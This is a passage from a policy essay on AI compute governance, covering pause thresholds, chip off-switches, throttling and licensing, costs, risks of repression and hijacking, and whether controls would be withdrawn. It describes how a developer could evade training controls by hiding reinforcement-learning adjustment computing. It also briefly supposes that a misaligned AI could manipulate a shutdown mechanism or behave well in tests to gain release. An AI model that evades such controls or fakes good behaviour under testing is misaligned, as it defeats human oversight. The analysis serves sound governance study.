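Other plans set a training threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" built on such thresholds, and notes that regulators often suggest 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a first limit. The paper prefers a limit on computation to a test of dangerous abilities because officials can measure computation in advance, whereas a test can miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Because any fixed limit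 goes out of date as algorithms improve, the paper proposes lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. An expert panel would have to keep doing this for as long as the capacity stood ready.

The threshold may eventually become too low to police. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a review of eight proposals for off-switches and treaty verification, suggests that every such policy may break down once a training run needs so few chips that no one can find it.

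Training is hard to tell from inference, but inspectors could make conventional training impractical while letting text services continue. They could unplug the fastest cables between racks of chips and limit the remaining connections to around 100 kilobytes a second. This would work because racks used for conventional training constantly send one another huge sets of corrections to the model, while chips that answer users' questions exchange little more than text.

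A developer could use reinforcement learning to get around these limits. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. A cheating developer could generate them on its declared chips while inspectors watched, and use perhaps 5 per cent of its hardware, in a hidden data centre, to calculate the adjustments.

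To block this, inspectors would probably need at least one of three abilities that go beyond the early prototypes. They could require proof that approved work takes up more than 95 per cent of the declared chips' computing or memory, which would leave too little for secret attempts. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. A three-gigabyte piece of an updated model takes more than eight hours to load at 100 kilobytes a second, so it would never finish loading between wipes. Or they could rerun a sample of outputs to confirm that an approved model produced them. This check would have to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic able to carry anything else. Early prototypes left about 1 per cent, because the same model run twice does not give exactly the same output.

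These look like engineering problems that a funded team could solve, perhaps quickly. But the solutions may not last, because they all rely on training having to move large amounts of data between machines. Researchers are already finding ways to train with less communication, and capable AI systems could find more. Keeping the checks effective would therefore take a permanent research programme.

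### Models and research

Chips matter less once outsiders have copies of a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues would therefore limit the public release of the most capable models and have developers protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their unpublished methods. They give a high grade to restrictions on release, a medium grade to security, and a low grade to models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes.

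Much of this security would be useful even without a halt, because developers have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft. Restricting open release would be a greater loss if alignment proves easy, because small companies and academics would go without models they could have used safely. That loss would begin early if governments restricted release in advance, which they might want to do because a published model can't be recalled.

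The case for including research oversight in a standby system is the weakest. Barnett and colleagues include it because better algorithms could undermine a halt on training. They describe banning specific lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers to enforce the ban. But they also say that a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on research. A government could leave out research oversight until it had ordered a halt and seen that better algorithms were undermining the halt.

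### Building the switch into the chip

Some engineers would enforce limits inside the chip, where software cannot change them. The crudest version is an embedded off-switch, a small module that shuts the chip down when it receives an order with a valid cryptographic signature. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) objects that such a switch also stops any harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure.

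With two colleagues at Princeton, they propose slowing the chip instead. An AI chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so their design restricts the fast memory shared across the chip and the smaller memory beside each processor. When they cut the shared memory to an eighth of its normal capacity, the chip processed a language model's prompts up to 80 per cent more slowly but generated its answers at almost the same speed. Making that memory eight times slower to respond slowed the answers by 80 per cent and hardly affected prompt processing.

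The design adds fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. That is roughly one transistor in every 200,000 on Nvidia's A100, the chip modelled. Performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. These results come from detailed simulations of inference, not training, and nobody has yet built the chip. If training slowed by the same 80 per cent, a five-month run would take 25 months, unless the developer had five times as many chips. Throttling would be a more reliable way to slow development during an investigation than to enforce a long halt.

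A chip with an off-switch keeps running until a stop order arrives, so someone who wants to defeat the switch can try to block the order, as Ma and Forzani acknowledge. Licensing, one of the mechanisms in the Compute Pause Button, reverses the default. A licensed chip works only while it has a current permit, and blocking messages cannot keep it going. The drawback is that somebody must issue permits continually, for years in which no halt takes place, and a failure at the licensing office could stop hospitals' and banks' computers as well as a rogue training run. Licensing therefore has a higher standing cost than a switch. (Both also need protection against whoever might steal or misuse the cryptographic keys.)

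The circuitry would cost almost nothing per chip, but designing it into commercial products and testing it against attackers would cost more. Chips already sold have neither kind of switch, and spending more cannot change that.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that would depend less on watching what chips do. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained it to the science magazine Nautilus. Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which lack some operations that training requires and might run only models that had passed safety standards. Owners would register their existing chips, keep them under supervision and gradually retire them.

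*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Holliday and two co-authors in Mint, argues that a pause is possible largely because frontier training needs so many chips. Someone training a small model on one computer might never be caught, but going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. An evader would have to disguise the work of that many chips as something else, such as lucrative inference.

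Reinforcement learning makes it easier to pass training off as inference than they suggest, because so much of the work is inference. The inference-only chips they describe would help, because they would run only approved models. Training changes the model with every adjustment, so the chips could not generate attempts with the altered versions. If these chips work as described, they would close a gap that is hard to close by inspecting ordinary chips.

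Taalas, a Toronto start-up, takes this idea to the extreme by etching a finished model permanently into silicon. Its first chip, the HC1, holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the company claims that the HC1 uses about 200 watts and generates about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. No independent tests had confirmed those figures. The HC1 also has memory for adapters, small add-ons that modify how the fixed model behaves. A developer could train adapters elsewhere and load them onto the chip, so regulators would have to decide whether to allow that.

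Stopping production should also let a pause last longer than monitoring alone would. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which the supply of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other side would have to respond. In one worked example, the agreement can hold only through month 18.9. A ban on new training chips ought to slow this loss of response time, though better algorithms would still reduce it.

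The plan would be difficult at first because new chips take time to design and manufacture, and until they replace the old ones, a halt would depend on the inspection methods that remain unproven. Fithian concedes that these tools are still in development and will probably take time to become reliable. The Mint article adds that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervened.

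Most of the expense would come only with a halt, when chip makers lost their most valuable products and data centres replaced working equipment. Keeping the plan ready would require the census, an agreement with the main suppliers and tested designs for the new chips. The market may not provide those designs because, as the Mint article notes, model-specific chips have limited appeal while companies replace their frontier models so often. A government that wanted the designs in reserve would have to pay for prototypes itself, even though it would hope never to mass-produce the chips.

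### What it would cost to keep ready

No published budget covers halting capacity as a whole. The best precedent is the network that detects nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. Its members built the monitoring network anyway, and roughly nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are in operation. They pick up shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air.

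The network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cost about $1 billion to build. The organisation in Vienna that runs it has a budget of around $130 million a year, which also covers data analysis and preparation for inspections. The network's stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It began sharing data with tsunami warning centres after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and in 2011 it tracked radioactive material from the Fukushima accident. States have paid to maintain this capacity for almost thirty years even though the treaty is not in force, and they have had some benefit from it in the meantime.

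Chip monitoring is harder than the comparison with test-ban monitoring suggests. A station can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, without the testing state's consent. A training run gives off heat and draws electricity, but so does a data centre running chatbots. To tell them apart, inspectors need access to the building and often to the machines, where companies keep their most valuable secrets. AI hardware and algorithms also change every year, while the physics of explosions stays the same. Even the test-ban organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force, so its members have in effect agreed to pay for remote monitoring while holding the more intrusive part of the system in reserve.

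A rough calculation shows which parts of a chip-monitoring regime would be expensive. The assumptions here are invented:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, analysts and research | A small agency | $100 million |
| Resident inspectors | 500 data centres with four inspectors each, at $250,000 per inspector | $500 million |
| Monitoring equipment | $2 million per data centre, replaced every five years | $200 million |
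| Computing lost to checks | 1 per cent of $500 billion worth of chips that last five years | $1 billion |

The total is $1.8 billion a year, about 14 times the test-ban budget. More than half is the value of computing lost to the checks, which depends heavily on how efficient they are. If the checks took up 5 per cent of the chips' capacity, the lost computing alone would cost $5 billion. But the checks do not have to run continuously before a halt. A government could install and test the equipment, then leave it switched off, reducing the total to about $800 million plus the cost of occasional drills. If it also left out the resident inspectors and their equipment, only the $100 million for the agency would remain.

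The agency's budget is in line with one real proposal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. That sum would fund all of the centre's work, most of which has nothing to do with a halt, but it suggests that a national register with a technical staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year rather than billions.

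These figures leave out the time developers would spend on compliance and any sales chip makers would lose because customers disliked having a switch in their hardware. They also leave out the harm from repression and from controls that outlive their purpose. But the standing monetary cost looks modest for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on chips. Running costs would give an optimist a reason to reject halting capacity only if the design were much more expensive than the basic ones.

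### Could it wait until it is needed?

Even a modest cost is wasteful if governments could put it off. An optimist might reasonably propose that they build nothing now, watch the evidence, and begin work if alignment starts to look hard.

Barnett and colleagues reply that international tracking of AI hardware should begin soon because it "will only become more difficult if delayed". In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If a register opened today and the stock grew tenfold in two years, the register would then cover about 90 per cent of total computing power, even if officials never found any of the older chips. If they instead waited two years and opened the register on the day a halt began, they would have to find all the chips at once. And if the halt also stopped chip production, there would be no new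 registered chips to reduce the share they had missed.

Even after a late start, investigators could reconstruct much of a chip register from existing records. Fithian points out that AI chips are expensive capital goods, so their buyers declare them to claim tax deductions and leave extensive records. But a tax return identifies a chip's buyer, who may no longer have it, and foreign governments might not share their tax returns. These gaps matter because a cheating developer might need to hide only about 5 per cent of its hardware.

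Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* is more pessimistic, arguing that the American government lacks the staff and technical resources to verify a nationwide moratorium. Officials would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and would have no easy way even to list the organisations that should do so. This objection applies to a halt ordered without preparation. A chip register would answer part of it by showing who owned enough hardware to matter, but the government would still need to hire inspectors.

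Switches inside chips need an even earlier start, since they work only in chips made after the design is ready. Each year of delay adds another year's chips to the stock without switches. A government can wait until a halt begins to shut down factories, because shutdowns take little preparation and do most of their damage once they are in force.

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments will need much more invasive measures if they wait until dangerous systems are in use, and that limited oversight of a few key inputs now could reduce later intrusion. This is plausible for chips, since a government that has lost track of the large data centres may end up searching small ones. But the argument would not justify limited oversight if alignment proves easy and the later intrusion never comes.

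The cheapest hedge would therefore be a chip register, continued work on verification and a switch design ready for a future generation of chips. It might cost about $100 million a year, but a government that bought only this would still have to recruit and train its inspectors after a danger had been identified.

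## Could the monitoring be used for repression or be hijacked?

Even if the capacity to halt AI development were cheap to run, it could do a lot of damage if misused. The government running it could use it against opponents, or an outsider could break in to spy or sabotage. The harm in either case would depend on what the system reveals and what it can switch off.

### What each level of monitoring reveals

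Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) see promise in using computing power to govern AI, but they warned early on, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that governments could use control over chips to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

A chip register shows which organisations own large numbers of AI chips, and where. It reveals little about private individuals, who don't own data-centre chips in large numbers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. They still want policymakers to ask, before setting up an international register, how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse it and whether small owners could be exempt. A complete register would also be useful to saboteurs, because cloud companies publish little about the location and capacity of their largest sites.

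Chips could confirm their own location to keep a register current. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and the chip answers with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

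Most developers rent their computing, however, so a list of owners would consist mostly of cloud companies. To learn who is training a model, a government also needs those companies to identify their customers and report large jobs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for such checks on foreign customers who bought enough computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much computing costs $100 million or more, which no university laboratory or campaign group would spend. A much lower threshold would add universities and small firms to the government's records, and the thresholds in the Compute Pause Button are meant to fall as algorithms improve.

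Inspecting what the chips are doing is far more sensitive, because data centres handle medical records, unreleased products and people's conversations with chatbots. Sastry and colleagues call careless monitoring of this kind "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. Some methods for telling training from inference expose more than others. Inspectors can slow the cables between racks, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, without reading anything. To rerun a sample of outputs, they need the model and users' questions, unless a sealed machine does the checking for them. Those questions could be as revealing as tapped phone calls, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

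Oversight of research goes further still, because it means watching people. Barnett and colleagues include tracking key researchers' locations and employers to make sure none has joined a secret project. Police states watch dissidents in much the same way. There might be few of these researchers, but they would be watched because of what they know, without being suspected of breaking a rule.

The monitoring could also reach ordinary households. Barnett and colleagues list measures that include limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips, and possibly monitoring of some of this hardware. They hope to exempt consumers unless dangerous models have already spread or training one takes very little computing power.

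### What a repressive government would gain

A government that wants to silence people rarely needs a chip register, because it can tap their phones, demand records from their internet provider, arrest them or cut off their electricity. Since 2023 China has required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and it enforces this through registration and penalties rather than controls inside the chips. A few American cloud companies own much of the computing power used for AI outside China, and a US president willing to ignore the courts could already pressure them to drop a customer.

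A switch inside the chip would add more to the risk of repression, because it works without the cooperation of a company or its employees. Officials who want to cut off an opponent today must find a company that will obey, and its employees may refuse, sue or talk to a journalist. Sastry and colleagues say automatic enforcement has the advantage of making penalties much more certain, but it would also do this for unjust penalties.

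Such a switch would also work across borders, because controls built into a chip keep working wherever it goes and whoever owns it. A government that held the keys could therefore shut down computers its police could not reach, such as those used by a newspaper in exile or by an entire foreign country.

A government could do its opponents much more harm if it could stop inference as well as training. An opposition party would use finished models, to translate leaflets or search through documents, rather than train frontier models itself, so a power confined to very large training runs would hardly affect it. A licence that every chip needs in order to run would be far more dangerous, because withholding it would stop inference too.

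The inference-only chips in the hardwired pause could also be used for censorship if they ran only approved models. Whoever granted approval could reject a model for discussing a massacre or explaining how to get around censorship, and owners could not run an unapproved model on the same hardware. Proponents intend approval to depend on safety, and courts could hold officials to that unless the government already controlled the courts.

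Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that enforcing a worldwide halt risks permanent tyranny. One reply is that people would abandon a halt before they accepted tyranny to keep it. This is plausible in a democracy, where voters can remove a government that goes too far. It is less reassuring for people whose governments already rule without their consent, because they would have no say in whether the halt continued. The reply also does not cover a government that accepts monitoring for safety and later becomes repressive. The danger then depends on how much power the system gives that government, which would be very little for a register of large data centres but a great deal for a system that could shut off inference worldwide.

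### Two wiretapping systems that intruders exploited

Outsiders may want control of the monitoring system as much as governments do. The best precedent is telephone wiretapping. Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls when a court or another authority orders it, and intruders have exploited this capability on a large scale at least twice.

In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people on Vodafone's Greek network. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an American embassy employee. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the method in 2007 for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

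An upgrade in 2003 gave Vodafone's Ericsson telephone exchanges a function that could copy the sound of a call to a second line. Vodafone received this function even though it had not bought Ericsson's separate software for managing lawful taps and keeping a record of them. The intruders planted a hidden program in four exchanges, used it to turn on the copying function directly, and sent the calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones. The program also altered the exchanges' reports so that technicians would not see it running. Without the management software, nobody could compare the active taps with a list of authorised ones.

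The tapping began around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004 and lasted until March 2005. An update to the intruders' program interfered with text messages in January, and Ericsson found the program while investigating the fault. Vodafone promptly removed it, which alerted the intruders and made them harder to trace. The Greek communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million. No court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

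Monitoring equipment that is installed but left switched off until a halt could be hijacked as Vodafone's copying function was. That function was also installed and unused, and the intruders only had to turn it on. A dormant control may even be more vulnerable than an active one, because fewer people look at it. It would be safer to keep the design on paper, or to put the circuitry in chips and have logs and audits in place that would reveal its use.

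The second case involves Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement. It emerged in the autumn of 2024 that the group had penetrated several American telephone carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to build networks on which they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

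The hackers seem to have entered through ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched routers and stolen passwords. They reached information connected with the wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, copied information about law enforcement requests made under court orders, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of the year the White House counted nine carriers among the victims, and officials believed the stolen records covered more than a million people.

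Beijing could learn from a list of court-ordered taps which of its agents the FBI had identified. Officials had to advise people in sensitive positions to use encrypted messaging apps, although the FBI had argued for years that strong encryption obstructed its investigations. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law also required carriers to secure their networks, but it reversed the ruling that November.

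Public accounts do not establish that Salt Typhoon used the wiretapping equipment to listen to calls. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of holding sensitive records than of the danger of hijacked controls. In the Greek case, intruders did turn a control against the people it was supposed to protect. Two cases are too few to show how often such intrusions happen. Police in many countries have used lawful interception for decades, mostly without known scandal, but the Greek intruders went unnoticed for months and others may never have been detected.

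A chip register contains no conversations, so a thief would learn much less from it than Salt Typhoon learned from the carriers. Inspection records would be more valuable to a thief. Sastry and colleagues expected a regulator's files on frontier training to be "a uniquely attractive target" for spies, and noted that secrets could also leak when a regulator's employee moved to a competing firm. A theft could also spread the methods that the regulator was trying to contain.

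The worst outcome of a hijacked off-switch is a mass shutdown. An enemy who obtained the keys could disable a country's AI data centres at the start of a war, or threaten to. Sastry and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might manipulate the mechanism. They think remote shutdown may be warranted only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. An optimist about alignment doesn't think the expected harm is that high, so Sastry and colleagues' reasoning gives the optimist good grounds to reject a remote switch.

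### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

Governments and chip makers are already arguing about such controls because of smuggling. In May 2025 members of both American parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would require makers of advanced chips to verify where their products end up. The bill is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips that the United States will not sell them. Its House sponsors included Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act more than a year later.

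China reacted before the bill had advanced. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. It claimed American AI experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature, and it demanded supporting documents. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. No public finding seems to have followed.

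Nvidia set out its case at greater length the next week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that the owner cannot remove and a hacker may find. Its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems as well as in AI laboratories, so an attacker could do harm far beyond AI. Nvidia accepts features such as remote phone wiping because they are optional and the user controls them. It compares a hardwired switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

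Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the American government promoted in 1993. The government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen with legal authority. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This flaw let users evade the control, but it did not let outsiders listen. The Clipper Chip supports Nvidia's claims that such designs fail and that customers distrust them, but the Greek case is better evidence that intruders can take them over.

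Nvidia's strongest arguments apply to a secret or universal switch. A switch confined to large AI data centres would leave out the scanners and games consoles on its list, though hospitals may depend on services that run in those data centres. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since customers abroad may avoid chips that Washington can track or disable. It is hard to tell from China's behaviour how many would. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reports that China later decided to limit purchases of the more powerful H200 to special circumstances, largely because Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry. American restrictions had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to zero.

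The Chip Security Act would let companies verify a chip's location, but it would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, explains that companies could use site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still opposed the requirements in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

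The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031, not counting the cost to chip makers. It had not become law by early December, and supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill already includes it.

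Support grew in November after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation over suspected smuggling. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of tighter rules who saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill.

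Nvidia will use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips some overseas cloud providers hold and where, for audits by the Commerce Department. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tracking that Nvidia defended in 2025 was optional, but it will be mandatory for these providers. They will know about it, and it does not turn anything off.

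Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. Officials could then deny access to computing, a power the Chip Security Act does not give them. Critics who call both bills "kill switches" miss this difference, as do supporters who treat licensing as a small technical addition to tracking.

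### How far the safeguards have got

The simplest safeguard is to exempt small computers from monitoring. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and chips not designed for AI, and some existing rules already target large sites. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, an American export rule of November 2026 uses a data centre's capacity as one trigger for requiring a licence. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than any household owns but far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that a frontier training run may use. A size limit protects ordinary people as long as dangerous training needs a large site, but Sastry and colleagues warn that this may change, since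 developers might learn to link many gaming chips together.

A more ambitious safeguard would let inspectors learn only whether a company was obeying the rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest that inspectors might receive a single bit, a yes or a no. One model is the "information barrier" from nuclear inspection, a device that measures a warhead and confirms that it has the declared properties without showing its design. For AI, a protected processor could check a record of a chip's work against the limit on training and send out only the result.

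Parts of such a system exist. Some chips can already prove their identity cryptographically, and engineers have demonstrated location checks on the H100. Methods for checking what a chip computes are much less advanced. In one method, called proof-of-learning, developers save snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them to confirm that the computation took place. Researchers have since found ways to forge these proofs. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues still gave monitoring through the chip's hardware their lowest readiness grade.

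Even a perfect proof would leave two problems. The first is that each side has to trust the processor that produces the answer, and the H20 affair suggests that China would not trust an American-designed one without inspecting it closely. The second is that a repressive government could ban models that criticise it and use the same proof to enforce the ban, even though cryptography can hide everything except whether a company has complied. Preventing that takes legal limits on which rules officials may impose. Sastry and colleagues propose such limits, along with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and a review of the controls at least once a year.

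A third approach is to divide control of the switch. Cryptographers can already design a lock that opens only when several people sign, and nuclear weapons have locks that need more than one authorised person. Suppose five independent bodies each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. If shutting chips down takes three keys, the chance that wrongdoers get enough keys is about 0.9 per cent, against 10 per cent for a single key. Requiring all five would cut it to 0.001 per cent. But if each body also had a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, requiring all five would block a necessary shutdown about 41 per cent of the time.

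These figures assume that the key-holders fail independently. If one president appoints all five, or all five use the same faulty software, the protection largely disappears.

Shared control can make matters worse under licensing. If a chip needs a licence signed by every party in order to run, any one of them can deny computing to an opponent by refusing to sign, whereas an ordinary off-switch under shared control stops a chip only when several parties agree. In the example above, the chance that at least one of the five is in the wrong hands is again about 41 per cent. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version of this design, in which several parties vote on risky training runs, and acknowledge that it could either disperse power or give each veto holder a great deal of it. For limiting repression, a switch that needs several signatures to stop a chip is therefore better than a licence that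 needs several to keep it running.

| Safeguard | What exists | What is still only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting controls to large sites | Capacity thresholds in American export rules | The same limit in an international halt |
| Revealing only location | Nvidia's tracking tool; delay-based checks demonstrated on H100 chips | Checks that work when the owner is determined to hide a chip |
| Revealing only compliance | Proof of a chip's identity; information barriers for warheads | Reliable yes-or-no proofs about what a data centre has trained |
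| Shared control | Multi-signature cryptography; locks on nuclear weapons | AI chips that several governments can stop only together |

Barnett and colleagues also count extreme concentration of power among the dangers that a halt would address, because AI itself could give a government unprecedented means of surveillance and control. A dictator today needs informers, censors and soldiers, any of whom may refuse orders, but more capable AI could do much of their work without refusing.

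This argument still holds if alignment proves easy, because an aligned system would work as well for a dictator as for anyone else. Someone optimistic about alignment who worries that compute monitoring will help dictators should worry at least as much that obedient AI will help them.

But halting capacity helps only if someone can use it against such a government. A halt on training would leave existing models running, and they can already sort through intercepted messages. A dictator who controlled the national switch would not use it to stop his own surveillance. Other countries might withhold new chips from him or detect a large secret data centre, and a register would help them do both. To prevent more powerful tools of repression from being developed at all, governments would have to order an actual halt and accept the losses it caused, even though alignment was easy. The argument therefore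 answers some of the concern about a register, which could expose a dictator's build-up of chips while giving him little new power. It is a much weaker justification for a remote switch over inference, which could become one of his tools.

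## Would the controls be withdrawn if the danger passed?

Optimists fear that governments would keep their controls over AI even after alignment had proved easy. Political economists call it a ratchet when controls expand during a crisis and do not fully contract afterwards. A chip register that does little harm in its first year could do much more harm over thirty years, especially if officials keep adding to it.

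### How a crisis leaves powers behind

The best-known account of the ratchet is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs traces the growth of the American federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression. In his account, government grows at its normal pace until a crisis strikes, then expands suddenly and stays large while the crisis lasts. It shrinks afterward, but not to the level it would have reached without the crisis, and then normal growth resumes.

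Higgs argues that the expansion happens partly because people expect the government to act at once in an emergency. Few of them know enough to judge its plans, so officials have more freedom to do what they prefer. Officials also tend to command resources rather than buy them, because commands hide the cost. Paying volunteer soldiers market wages requires taxes that everyone notices, whereas conscription puts much of the cost on the conscripts. The cost of a limit on AI training would also be hard to see, since the limit would take little from the treasury and nobody could point to the products that a forbidden model would have made possible.

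Some of the new powers survive because the agencies that use them employ the leading experts, who argue for keeping the powers, and because some businesses come to profit from the rules. Higgs thinks precedent and habit matter too. A 1917 law let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency as a wartime measure, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in peacetime to close the banks in 1933. People who have lived under controls also find that elections and newspapers continue, so they take the next warning about controls less seriously.

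An AI halt would similarly give some groups a reason to keep the controls. Inspectors and the makers of verification equipment would depend on it for their income, and developers with approved models would be protected from new competitors. If a court upheld one emergency limit on training, the next would be easier to defend.

The evidence that government generally stays larger after a crisis is mixed. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American budgets since 1800. Spending appeared to ratchet upwards after the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars, but after he accounted for war-related spending and the similarity of each year's budget to the last, the effect was clear only for the First World War and the Depression. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, points out that Sweden avoided both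 world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bjørnskov and Rode studied 68 countries between 1975 and 2010 and concluded that a government's response to a crisis depends on its ideology.

In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs objects that many economists have treated his theory as being only about government spending. His main concern is the extent of government authority, which is also the more relevant measure for AI. But authority is harder to measure than spending, so the case for a ratchet depends heavily on individual examples.

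### Why a temporary halt might be extended

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) applies a similar worry to AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, keep extending a pause meant to be short, or write rules too strict for anyone to meet.

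He expects extensions by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If developers had to rule this out before a halt could end, he doubts they would succeed within decades. People with other reasons to dislike AI, such as fear for their jobs, might also support extending the halt.

His argument is strongest against a rule that demands proof, which regulators of other technologies seldom require. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They ended the moratorium within about a year, after agreeing on containment measures for each type of experiment, and the American government relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur. Officials could likewise set a standard short of certainty for ending an AI halt. Their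 job would be harder than the biologists', because an AI system, unlike bacteria, might behave well in tests in order to be released. Even if alignment is easy, that may be difficult to recognise.

The second obstacle to ending a halt is the overhang, the stock of unused chips and methods that would cause the jump in capability Belrose predicted. Matthew Barnett argues that governments would expect this jump, so they may keep extending the halt or lift it only very slowly.

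A slow release could take longer than the halt itself. If training methods became three times as efficient every year during a five-year halt, and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a given budget would buy about 970 times as much effective computing at the end as at the start (243 times from better methods, multiplied by 4 from cheaper chips). Officials could avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit on effective computing tenfold each year. But continued progress would multiply what the budget could buy by roughly four each year, so the limit would take more than seven years to catch up, bringing the total period of controls to over twelve years.

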